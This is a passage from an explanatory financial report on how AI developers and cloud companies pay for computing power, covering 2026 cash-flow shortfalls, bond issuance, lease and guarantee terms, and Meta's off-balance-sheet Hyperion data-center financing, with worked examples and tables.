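# Debt, leases and vendor financing: how AI developers pay for more computing power than their cash would buy

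## How AI companies pay for computing power

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, need a great deal of computing power, or compute. Until about 2024, the largest cloud companies paid for almost all of their compute with cash from their existing businesses, such as advertising, software and retail. During 2026, their spending exceeded the cash from those businesses. They now cover the difference with bonds, new shares and long leases, while some AI developers rely on chipmakers and cloud companies to invest in them or guarantee their bills.

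### What a training run uses, and two ways to count its cost

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model, separate from the experiments before it and the use of the model afterwards. It occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips for weeks or months, along with the buildings that house and cool them and enough electricity to run them day and night. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so the developer needs a large, tightly connected cluster for the whole period.

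One can state the cost of the run as the price of that cluster, or as the share of the price that the run uses up. The two figures lie far apart. Take a cluster that costs $10 billion. As a guide to how such a sum divides, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, quotes a statement to investors by Alphabet, Google's parent company. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went to data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. On that split the $10 billion buys $6.5 billion of equipment and $3.5 billion of buildings and power systems. Suppose the equipment lasts six years, the buildings last 20 (a round assumption within Alphabet's range) and the run takes a quarter of a year. The run then uses up:

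¼ × ($6.5 billion ÷ 6) + ¼ × ($3.5 billion ÷ 20) ≈ $271 million + $44 million = $315 million

That is about 3% of the purchase price, before electricity and staff.

The estimate depends heavily on how long the chips are assumed to last. Some investors, including Michael Burry, argue that three or four years is more realistic than the five or six that cloud companies assume. At three years, the same run would use up about $585 million. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, finds that the market so far supports the longer lives, because rents and second-hand prices have held up even for Nvidia chips that went on sale three to six years ago. It adds that today's shortage of compute partly explains this, so the evidence could weaken if the shortage ends.

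The used-up share is better for comparing what two models cost to make, but the purchase price matters more for financing, because someone has to provide the $10 billion before the run starts. The cluster's owner recovers that money only over the following years, as the cluster trains other models, runs experiments or serves users, and each month the chips sit idle raises the real cost of all their other work. A developer with $315 million to spend can therefore do the run only if another company owns the cluster and agrees to rent it out.

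### Owners and renters

Most of the owners are hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. A smaller group, the neoclouds, are younger companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. Hyperscalers can draw on the profits of an established business, while neoclouds have little to offer a lender besides their chips and their customers' contracts.

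OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. They sign contracts, often for years ahead, with providers that build or lease the data centers. The provider bears the upfront cost and depends on the renter's financial health. FactSet describes dependence on these two customers as a theme across the hyperscalers, and it attributes Oracle's high and growing debt to its contracts to build capacity for OpenAI.

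Some companies have more than one of these roles. Alphabet trains its own models, rents out compute and has begun to sell its own AI chips, called TPUs, to other companies. Meta builds mainly for itself, but according to press reports in July 2026 it planned to sell spare capacity. Hyperscalers also rent capacity from others. Microsoft spent less than it had planned in the third quarter because outside companies were late in delivering capacity to it. The financing depends on who has promised to pay whom, and for how long.

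### When spending overtook cash

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it pays for long-lived assets. Capital expenditure is what it spends on those assets, including chips, buildings and power equipment. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company must find money elsewhere.

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, fitted a constant growth rate to each of the two totals for the five hyperscalers. It used quarterly figures from the companies' filings with the US securities regulator, from the second quarter of 2023, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. At those rates the ratio of spending to cash flow rises 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38), so a group that spends 72% of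 its operating cash flow in one year spends all of it in the next. Extended forward, the fitted lines cross around the third quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI counted only cash payments for property and equipment. It left out finance leases, under which a company commits to years of payments on equipment but pays little cash at signing. The count also includes assets unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI described its result as a simple extrapolation. Using a different starting date for the cash-flow trend moved the crossing anywhere between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and a seasonal adjustment delayed it by about one quarter.

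The companies published their third-quarter results in October. The table shows four of them alongside each company's crossing date under Epoch AI's trends.

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Operating cash flow | Cash capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | about mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | early 2027 |
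| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | +18.6 | third quarter of 2028 |
| Total | 175.5 | 201.6 | −26.1 | |

In Amazon's row, the capital expenditure comes from 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an account of the company's earnings call, and the free cash flow comes from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese business report on the season's results. Together they imply operating cash flow of about $42.4 billion. Coincidentally, Amazon (2026) reported a free cash outflow of the same size in its own release, for the twelve months to September, against operating cash flow of $168.3 billion. In its second-quarter release, Amazon (2026) had reported a twelve-month outflow of $7.6 billion. The increase of $34.8 billion in three months is consistent with a quarterly outflow of $33.5 billion if the quarter that dropped out of the twelve-month total had a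 small surplus.

Alphabet's capital spending overtook its operating cash flow well ahead of Epoch AI's trend, and its free cash flow had already been negative in the second quarter. Some of the shortfall may not recur. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier while operating income rose 30%, largely because of swings in items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and a growing stock of inventory. The company also paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion, without which free cash flow would still have been about minus $3.9 billion. Over the twelve months to September, free cash flow remained positive, at $19.7 billion.

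中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), a note on a Chinese financial news site, gives the four companies' combined free cash flow as minus $25.0 billion. This is close to the table's figure; companies define free cash flow in slightly different ways. The note reports that their capital expenditure grew 108% over the year, while their operating cash flow grew 10.4%. Capital expenditure was 115% of operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, and these growth rates imply that it was about 61% a year earlier. At Epoch AI's growth rates it would have reached only about 84%. The projected date was right, but spending grew faster than the trend and operating cash flow grew more slowly.

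*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the companies' capital expenditure, including Oracle's, at $556.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026, against operating cash flow of $542.9 billion. The $14 billion deficit compares with a surplus of $143.5 billion in the same months of 2025, and is the first in data that begin in 2011. Four of the companies had a combined deficit of about $26 billion in the third quarter alone, and Epoch AI's trend shows Oracle's spending exceeding its operating cash flow even earlier. The group must therefore still have had a surplus of roughly $12 billion or more in the first half, which matches Epoch AI's timing for when spending overtook operating cash flow.

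The hyperscalers are still profitable. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the quarter in which its cash ran short. It paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment but charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation against profit, because accountants spread the cost of an asset over its useful life. Similarly, a training run uses up only a share of the price of a cluster. Further depreciation will reduce Alphabet's profit in later years, even if the expected revenue doesn't arrive.

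The companies expect the shortfall to last. Fitzgerald puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, and thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects the five hyperscalers and SpaceX to have negative free operating cash flow in both years and to recover only by 2029.

### Where the rest of the money comes from

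A company can close part of the gap by drawing on savings or cutting other spending. Meta held more than $82 billion in cash and securities when its free cash flow turned negative (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). The five hyperscalers also cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion over nine months, by Ehsan's count.

FactSet calculates that the five companies' new debt rose from 9% of their capital expenditure in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026.

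Large technology companies, which had long avoided selling new shares, are also doing so again. In June 2026 Alphabet priced an offering of $84.75 billion, the largest ever by a company already on the stock market. Only part of it pays for data centers. FactSet's breakdown assigns $44.75 billion to general corporate purposes such as AI spending, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. The other $40 billion is a program of gradual share sales, mainly to cover taxes due on employees' stock awards, which saves Alphabet cash. In the third quarter the company raised $12.4 billion from new shares and $28.7 billion from notes, more than four times its shortfall. Meta is creating a class of shares that it could sell without weakening its founder Mark Zuckerberg's control.

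Shareholders who buy new stock have no claim to repayment, so a disappointing return lowers the value of their shares but cannot push the company into default. The cases that follow cover borrowing and leasing, which do create fixed obligations, and the support that suppliers give their customers.

### The terms of the contracts

A *bond* is a loan that a company divides up and sells to investors, paying interest on set dates and repaying the loan at the end. Microsoft, for example, priced $25 billion of bonds on October 29, 2026, its first sale of dollar bonds since 2017. The *credit spread* is the extra interest that a borrower pays above a government bond of the same length. If a ten-year government bond yields 4% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5%, the spread is one percentage point. Spreads depend heavily on credit ratings. Investment-grade ratings mark a borrower as unlikely to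 default, and Oracle has had the lowest of these ratings at S&P since July 2026.

Under a *lease*, a company pays rent to use an asset that somebody else owns. Oracle, for example, has signed leases with terms of 15 to 19 years that start between its fiscal years 2027 and 2029. Until a lease starts, the promise to pay is an off-balance-sheet obligation, which means accounting rules do not yet record it as debt. A *take-or-pay contract* commits a customer to pay for reserved capacity even if it goes unused. An AI developer that reserves $1 billion of compute a year for five years owes the full $1 billion even in a year when half the chips are idle. Owners of the capacity value these contracts because they can show them to lenders as a source of repayment.

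A *special-purpose vehicle* is a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. For instance, a cloud company and an investment fund might set up a vehicle that borrows $8 billion, builds a data center and repays the loan from the rent. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), by analysts at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes the usual form. The hyperscaler holds a minority stake and signs a long lease or a commitment to buy capacity, while private credit funds and other investors lend to the vehicle. Most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, although its rent pays the lenders. The paper calls this "shadow borrowing" and warns that trouble could spread through it, for example if a vehicle cannot renew its loans or a guarantee falls due.

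How much of a loss reaches the hyperscaler depends on the contracts. *Recourse* is a lender's right to collect from the parent company as well as from the project. If the vehicle fails and its $8 billion data center sells for $5 billion, a lender with full recourse can demand the missing $3 billion from the parent, while a lender with a non-recourse loan has to absorb it. A *residual value guarantee* puts some of that risk back on the hyperscaler. It is a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset is worth less than a set amount. A tenant that guarantees a value of $6 billion at the end of its lease pays $2 billion if the building sells for $4 billion.

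Vendor financing is a supplier's use of its own money, shares or credit to help customers buy its products. A chipmaker can invest in a customer directly, guarantee its rent, or give it warrants to encourage orders. A *warrant* is a right to buy a company's shares later at a price fixed now. The holder of a warrant on 10 million shares at $50 each gains $300 million if the price rises to $80, and loses nothing on the warrant if the price falls. People in the industry call the arrangement circular financing when the supplier's money or guarantee supports a company that is also its buyer. If that company failed, the supplier would lose future sales as well as the money it had put in or promised.

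## Corporate bonds: Amazon and Alphabet

### How a bond pays for compute

Amazon and Alphabet do most of their borrowing by selling bonds, often called notes, in their own names. The buyers have no claim on any particular data center. According to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the US securities regulator for the quarter to June, its notes are senior unsecured obligations that rank equally with each other. Alphabet owes the interest whether or not its chips earn anything, and can pay it from advertising revenue. It repays the principal in one sum when the bond matures.

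Since only interest falls due before then, a modest yearly payment supports a large purchase. At 5% interest, $1 billion a year carries:

$1 billion ÷ 0.05 = $20 billion

Suppose instead that the lender wants its money back in five equal yearly instalments, at 8% interest. The same $1 billion a year then carries:

$1 billion × (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) ÷ 0.08 ≈ $4 billion

Repaying principal in instalments limits borrowing more than a higher interest rate does. Payments of $1 billion a year would support only a $4.3 billion five-year loan at 5%, but would cover the interest on a $12.5 billion bond at 8%.

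The catch is that chips wear out or fall behind long before most of the bonds mature. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure. On that split, $20 billion buys $12 billion of equipment and $8 billion of data centers. With the same useful lives as before, six and 20 years, the company uses up this much each year:

$12 billion ÷ 6 + $8 billion ÷ 20 = $2.4 billion

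The full cost is $3.4 billion a year, including $1 billion in interest to bondholders. A company that sets nothing aside still owes the whole $20 billion after six years and needs another $12 billion for equipment to keep the cluster current. To repay the debt within those six years, it would have to pay about $3.9 billion a year.

Hyperscalers' bonds typically run much longer than that. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) summarizes a study by AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. The study found that the five hyperscalers sold about $160 billion of dollar debt in the first three quarters of 2026, with an average maturity of 16.5 years, or nearly three generations of equipment. Alphabet sold the longest-dated debt, sterling notes that pay 6.125% and are due in 2126. It would replace its servers about 16 times before repaying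 the notes. At that interest rate, £100 due in a century is worth about 26 pence today, so the buyers are paying almost entirely for the interest.

The company can manage the mismatch as long as the rest of its business brings in enough cash or investors will buy new bonds to replace the old ones. If the AI investment fails, shareholders bear the loss first, because the company still has to pay its bondholders. Bondholders lose interest or principal only if the whole company cannot pay, but the market price of their bonds can fall much sooner.

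In the first half of 2026 Alphabet's debt helped to pay for compute mainly by freeing the company's own cash for it. Nobody can trace a particular bond to a particular cluster. Alphabet's operating cash flow, at $84.9 billion, still exceeded the $80.6 billion it spent on property and equipment, but the company also raised $56.2 billion of debt. It spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and intangible assets, mostly to buy the security company Wiz, and $22.1 billion on stakes in unlisted companies. It also added $25.2 billion to its cash.

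### Who sold what in 2026

*By the Numbers*, an article in Chief Investment Officer, a magazine for institutional investors, reports figures from the fund manager Vanguard on bond sales by the five hyperscalers. The companies sold $20.1 billion in 2024, $93.3 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Their share of new US investment-grade bonds rose from 2% in 2024 to 11%.

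*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), published on November 30 and written by Invesco's head of North American investment-grade credit, lists dollar bonds of $63 billion for Amazon, $45 billion for Alphabet and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. Amazon also sold about $36 billion of bonds in other currencies, and Alphabet about $35 billion.

Filings and news reports broadly support Brill's figures for the two largest borrowers. Alphabet's quarterly report lists $50.8 billion of notes sold in the first half, and the company raised another $28.7 billion from notes in the third quarter. The total is $79.5 billion, against Brill's $80 billion. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of new long-term debt for the first quarter. In June it sold C$14 billion of bonds (US$10 billion), a record for the Canadian corporate market, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon issues record-setting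 Canadian dollar-denominated corporate bond deal* (2026). *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a dollar sale in July, and *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale* (Sunil, 2026) reports a £4.25 billion ($5.8 billion) sale in September. Amazon's total is about $94 billion, against Brill's $99 billion.

Brill's totals appear to stop around the end of September. His dollar figures add up to $158 billion, close to AMRO's total for the first three quarters. He also writes that Microsoft had issued no debt in 2026, although it sold $25 billion of bonds a month before his article appeared. The table adds the large sales since late October.

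| $ billion, 2026 | Dollar bonds, per Brill | Other currencies, per Brill | Sales since late October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | 36 | 13 | 112 |
| Alphabet | 45 | 35 | 4 | 84 |
| Meta | 25 | – | 25 | 50 |
| Oracle | 25 | – | – | 25 |
| Microsoft | – | – | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 158 | 71 | 67 | 296 |

Alphabet's $4 billion is the C$6 billion Canadian bond sale that BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026) reports. The table leaves out Alphabet's first Hong Kong and Singapore dollar bonds, also sold in November, so its total is slightly low. The total is still at the top of the $228 billion to $296 billion range that EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives for the five companies.

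Alphabet's filing shows how widely the company spread its first-half borrowing:

| Alphabet's notes, sold January–June 2026 | $ billion | Due | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 20.0 | 2029–2066 | 3.70%–5.75% |
| Euro | 10.2 | 2030–2063 | 3.20%–4.80% |
| Sterling | 7.3 | 2029–2126 | 4.13%–6.13% |
| Canadian dollar | 6.0 | 2031–2056 | 3.65%–5.00% |
| Swiss franc | 3.8 | 2029–2051 | 0.43%–1.87% |
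| Japanese yen | 3.6 | 2029–2066 | 1.97%–4.60% |

Selling in several currencies reaches more buyers. The low Swiss rates may not save Alphabet money, because it has to repay in francs and the franc may rise against the dollar. Amazon's terms are similar. The euro notes that Amazon (2026) registered with the US regulator mature between 2028 and 2064, and the fixed-rate ones pay 2.8% to 4.85%. Its Canadian notes pay 3.4% to 5%, and the last are due in 2056, according to Amazon's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2026).

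None of Alphabet's 2026 notes in the table falls due before 2029, and as of June the company had only $2 billion of notes to repay within a year. Interest is the more immediate cost. It came to $1.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including the part that accountants add to the cost of unfinished buildings. That was about 4% of Alphabet's operating income, up from 1% a year earlier.

On December 1 Amazon priced $13 billion of convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares (Newsroom America, *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030*, 2026). The notes pay only 0.75% a year because buyers can also convert them at $341.23 a share, 30% above the price that day. Amazon is spending $1.385 billion of the proceeds on capped calls, options that offset some of the dilution if holders convert. Counting that sum as a borrowing cost, Amazon receives about $11.6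 billion now and repays $13 billion in January 2030. The effective cost is about 4.6% a year, provided the share price does not rise beyond the level the options cover.

### Can the companies afford it?

Brill argues that the headline sums make the borrowing look riskier than it is. Since the end of 2024 the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion, while their annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) has risen by $323 billion. Lenders often use EBITDA as a rough measure of the cash available to pay them. At 5%, interest on the new debt is about $18 billion a year, or 6% of the extra earnings. Brill also cites projections that EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it.

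Invesco manages portfolios that may hold these companies' bonds, so Brill has a stake in how investors see them. But he says he is keeping cash back because he expects prices to fall further as more companies compete for capital.

EBITDA excludes depreciation, so it is a generous measure for a business whose main assets wear out in a few years. If the $10 billion cluster from the earlier example earns $2 billion a year after running costs, its EBITDA is $2 billion however long the chips last. If the chips last six years, about $0.7 billion remains after depreciation to cover interest and profit. If they last three years, the cluster loses money before its owner pays any interest. Brill's comparison therefore shows that the companies can pay interest now, but not whether the clusters will earn back their cost. It also leaves out borrowing through special-purpose vehicles, as he acknowledges.

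Brill's case depends on the cash shortfall being temporary. He expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, so borrowing needs could begin to fall in 2028. The forecast can be tested against the capital spending that analysts expected in July, which Chief Investment Officer also reproduces. The five companies' operating cash flow was $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which implies about $724 billion for the full year. The table starts from that figure and applies growth of 23% a year, which is Epoch AI's trend, and 10%, which is roughly what four of the five companies achieved in the third quarter.

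| $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected capital expenditure | 1,080 | 1,190 | 1,150 |
| Free cash flow if operating cash flow grows 23% a year | −190 | −95 | +197 |
| Free cash flow if operating cash flow grows 10% a year | −284 | −314 | −187 |

At 23% growth, the result is close to Brill's forecast. At 10%, the companies would need almost $800 billion over three years, and the shortfall would continue past 2029. Temporary items, including Alphabet's fine, held down growth in the third quarter, so 10% may be too low. The companies could also cut their spending, but Brill's timetable already assumes spending levels off after 2027.

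### What investors charged in autumn 2026

Meta's recent sales show most clearly how much borrowing rates have risen, because it sold similar bonds almost exactly a year apart. Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025), dated October 30, 2025, gives rates of 4.2% on notes due in 2030 and 4.6% on notes due in 2032. On November 3, 2026, Meta agreed to pay 5.85% on notes due in 2031 and 6.25% on notes due in 2033, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). Both the five-year and seven-year rates rose by 1.65 percentage points, although Moody's still rated Meta Aa3, well within investment grade.

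Part of the increase reflects higher government bond yields, which raise costs for every borrower. The credit spread removes that effect. DoNews' *Meta发行150亿美元优先票据，AI融资成本上升* (2026) puts the spread on Meta's new 30-year bonds at 2.2 percentage points and the highest yield in the sale at 7.5%. Software wrote that brief, so its figures deserve some caution, but the sale size and lowest yield it gives match Reuters' report. The average spread on US investment-grade bonds was then a little under 0.8 points, according to Brill. That average includes shorter bonds, which usually carry smaller spreads, so the comparison somewhat overstates investors' caution about Meta in particular.

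Investors still wanted the bonds at those prices. Orders for Meta's 2026 dollar bond sale reached $58 billion, 3.9 times the amount on offer, according to DoNews. A year earlier, Meta drew $125 billion of orders for $30 billion of bonds, 4.2 times the amount on offer, according to the market report *Origination*.

The day after its dollar sale, Meta sold €9 billion of bonds in its first euro offering. Rijo (2026), in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*, reports rates of 4.3% to 6.4% and orders of €53 billion. The previous record for orders in a European corporate bond sale was €31 billion, set by the brewer AB InBev in 2016 (정, 2026, *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달*). Yet Meta paid 1.4 times what Alphabet did to borrow in euros (Ehsan, 2026, *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*). The large order book is weak evidence of confidence, since a generous yield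 attracts buyers who have doubts. The rating agency S&P kept Meta's rating at AA− but changed its outlook from stable to negative.

Alphabet found it easier to borrow in the autumn. Its Hong Kong and Singapore dollar bonds drew about US$5 billion of early orders, including some from the banks arranging the sale, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026), which gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The Hong Kong dollar bonds yielded 4.35% for two years and 5.2% for ten, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026).

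Investors had begun to treat hyperscalers differently from other borrowers before these sales. In September, Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* quoted John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, who had seen some AA- or A-rated bonds from hyperscaler-type companies trade at levels typical of BBB or BB, and BB is below investment grade. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, noted that the price of insurance against default had risen for hyperscalers' debt but stayed steady for banks' debt, and concluded that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' finances. Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank thought such worries might be overblown, given the borrowers' low debt and rising earnings. J.P. Morgan earns fees from these sales; Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055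 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026) lists a J.P. Morgan unit among the banks that handled Alphabet's Swiss offering.

The volume of bonds may also raise interest rates for other borrowers. AMRO found that the ten-year US government yield rose by about 0.04 percentage points more on days when hyperscalers announced bonds than on other days. The estimate is small and based on 14 sales, but AMRO's economists think it may understate the full response because investors often expect large deals in advance.

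Higher rates reduce the computing power that a company can finance with a given interest payment. At the 5.625% that Meta paid on 30-year bonds in October 2025, $1 billion a year covers the interest on $17.8 billion of debt. At 7.5%, it covers the interest on $13.3 billion, a quarter less. Strong borrowers may build anyway. Queen suggested that a company expecting a return of 30% to 50% on AI might hardly care about paying another half a point or a full point in interest. On $10 billion of bonds, a full point costs $100 million a year, compared with an expected return of $3 billion to $5 billion.

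## A special-purpose vehicle: Meta's Hyperion data center

Meta sells bonds in its own name, as Amazon and Alphabet do, but it also rents data centers that other companies borrow to build. In October 2025, two weeks before Meta's large bond sale that month, a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor LLC borrowed $27.3 billion for Hyperion, a campus in rural Louisiana. Meta will rent the whole site. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* gives its planned capacity as 2.064 gigawatts.

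### How the money moved

Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, formed a joint venture to build and own the campus. Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20%. Meta (2025) announced a total development cost of about $27 billion. The two sides fund this in proportion to their stakes, so Blue Owl's funds are responsible for about $21.6 billion and Meta for about $5.4 billion.

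That sum covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure, but not the chips, which Meta has to pay for separately. If servers and network equipment make up 60% to 65% of Hyperion's costs, as they do of Alphabet's, filling the campus would take another $40 billion to $50 billion. In July 2026 Meta raised its planned investment in the campus to more than $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*).

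Meta had already started building when it signed the deal. It transferred land and unfinished buildings to the venture, Blue Owl's funds added about $7 billion in cash, and the venture then paid Meta about $3 billion. The payment brought the two stakes to 80% and 20%. If $7 billion bought 80%, the venture was worth:

$7 billion ÷ 0.8 = $8.75 billion

Meta's 20% stake was then worth $1.75 billion, close to the $1.83 billion that Meta recorded for it at the end of 2025. Adding back the $3 billion payment implies that Meta had put in assets worth about $4.75 billion. The payment therefore returned most of Meta's early spending, and Meta could use that cash for other things.

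Lenders supplied most of Blue Owl's side of the money. The vehicle raised nearly $30 billion in debt and equity, according to The Information, which implies that its $27.3 billion of notes made up about nine-tenths of the total. The notes exceed the $21.6 billion that Blue Owl's funds owe for construction. Interest probably accounts for much of the difference, because the vehicle owes about $1.8 billion a year on the notes from the start and Meta pays no rent until 2029.

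Pimco, a large bond investor, initially held about $18 billion of the notes, according to PE Insights' *Pimco books $2bn gain on $27bn Meta data centre debt*. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, and Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet* (2025) describes the sale as the largest private-debt offering ever. The sale equaled about a quarter of the five hyperscalers' own bond sales that year.

MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unofficial wiki page, is the most detailed public account of the notes' terms. It lists an interest rate of 6.581% and a final repayment date in May 2049. The principal is repaid in instalments, unlike that of the Amazon and Alphabet bonds. S&P rated the notes A+, one notch below Meta's rating.

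### The lease and the guarantee

Meta will pay for Hyperion mainly through rent. In its report for the quarter to March, Meta (2026) put its initial lease commitment at about $12.31 billion. The leases start in 2029 and run for four years, an average of about $3.1 billion a year. Meta can renew them for a total of up to 20 years.

If the vehicle repays the notes in equal yearly amounts over 20 years from 2029, it has to pay about $2.5 billion a year. The rent covers that, but after four years the vehicle would still owe about $24 billion, which is most of the debt.

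Lenders would normally object to such a short lease. Rating agencies give little or no value to renewals that a tenant is free to refuse, according to *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) by Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on the Hyperion financing. The first term is commonly 15 years, with the debt sized to fit within it.

Meta made up for the short lease term with a residual value guarantee, which applies if it ends or declines to renew a lease and certain other conditions are met. The guaranteed values total about $28 billion, slightly more than the original debt, and fall over time. Each property has its own lease and guaranteed value, so Meta could give up one building and keep the others.

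The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations. The leases run for four years at a time, so Meta can leave after four, eight, 12 or 16 years. If it renews after 16 years, it owes rent until year 20, around the time the last notes fall due. Lenders can therefore rely on either the rent or the guarantee throughout the life of the debt. According to MTS, Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan found that the guaranteed amount exceeds the outstanding debt at every stage. Meta has not published the schedule of thresholds, so outsiders cannot confirm this.

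Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus after four years, when the vehicle still owes $24 billion and the guarantee threshold has fallen to $25 billion. The table shows three possible sale prices. Only the debt and threshold figures are loosely based on the real deal.

| Sale price, $ billion | Meta's guarantee payment | Repaid to lenders | Left for the venture's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 24 | 6 |
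| 20 | 5 | 24 | 1 |
| 10 | 15 | 24 | 1 |

If Meta left after four years and the campus sold for $10 billion, Meta would have paid $12 billion in rent and $15 billion under the guarantee. Staying for the other 16 years would cost about $48 billion in rent, so leaving would still save money if Meta had no use for the site.

The lenders get their $24 billion in all three cases, provided Meta can pay. Blue Owl's funds lose part of their gain when the sale price falls from $30 billion to $20 billion, but nothing more when it falls to $10 billion, because Meta bears the whole loss below the threshold. If Meta had built the campus itself and still owed $24 billion on its own bonds, a $10 billion sale would have left it $14 billion short, almost the same as under the guarantee.

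### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

The accounting treatment depends on three judgments, including whether Meta controls the venture. Under US rules, a company must consolidate such a vehicle, adding its assets and debts to the company's own, if the company can direct the activities that matter most to the vehicle's economic results and bears a significant share of its gains or losses. The guarantee clearly exposes Meta to losses, so whether it must consolidate the venture depends on who can direct those activities.

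Meta manages the construction and will manage the property. But it concluded that decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling buildings, have the greatest effect on the venture's results. Meta doesn't control those decisions, so it does not consolidate the venture. One could object that nobody will remarket the campus as long as Meta stays, and that Meta alone decides whether to stay.

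Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the conclusion without qualification but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for areas that require especially difficult judgment. EY called the assessment "especially challenging", according to *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in the capital markets magazine IFR. The piece argues that other companies cannot safely copy the structure because another auditor could reach a different conclusion.

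The length of the lease determines how much rent Meta will record. A tenant counts renewal periods only when it is "reasonably certain" to renew, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). Meta has recorded nothing yet because the leases haven't started. When they do, it will add a liability for the present value of the rent, about $11 billion for four years at a 5% discount rate. If Meta had to count all 20 years at the same rent, the liability would be about $38 billion.

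A guarantee payment counts as a liability only if it is probable. Meta judged that it was not, so it recorded no liability. Because the test is all-or-nothing, a company with a one-in-four chance of having to pay $10 billion would also record no liability, even though its expected cost is $2.5 billion.

Together, the judgments about renewal and the guarantee imply that Meta may well leave but would probably owe nothing if it did. Both can be true only if another company would buy or rent the campus at a good price. S&P took that view in October 2025. It did not add the guarantee to Meta's debt, because an outside appraisal had valued the campus well above the threshold. The vehicle had hired S&P to analyze the deal, though borrowers normally pay for their own ratings.

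Meta discloses the arrangement in the notes to its accounts, where it put its maximum loss at $45.99 billion at the end of March 2026. The filing gives three of the four parts of that total, and the fourth is found by subtraction.

| Meta's maximum exposure to Hyperion, March 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Value of its 20% stake | 2.4 |
| Rent for the first four years | 12.3 |
| Highest possible guarantee payment | about 28 |
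| Construction funding still to come | about 3.3 |
| Total | 46.0 |

The total assumes that the campus becomes worthless, so it is far above the likely cost. It also excludes the chips that Meta will install there. Hyperion is one of Meta's many commitments. In March, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that had yet to start, and by the end of September it had $454.52 billion of non-cancelable commitments, mostly for AI infrastructure, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026).

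### What Meta pays for the structure

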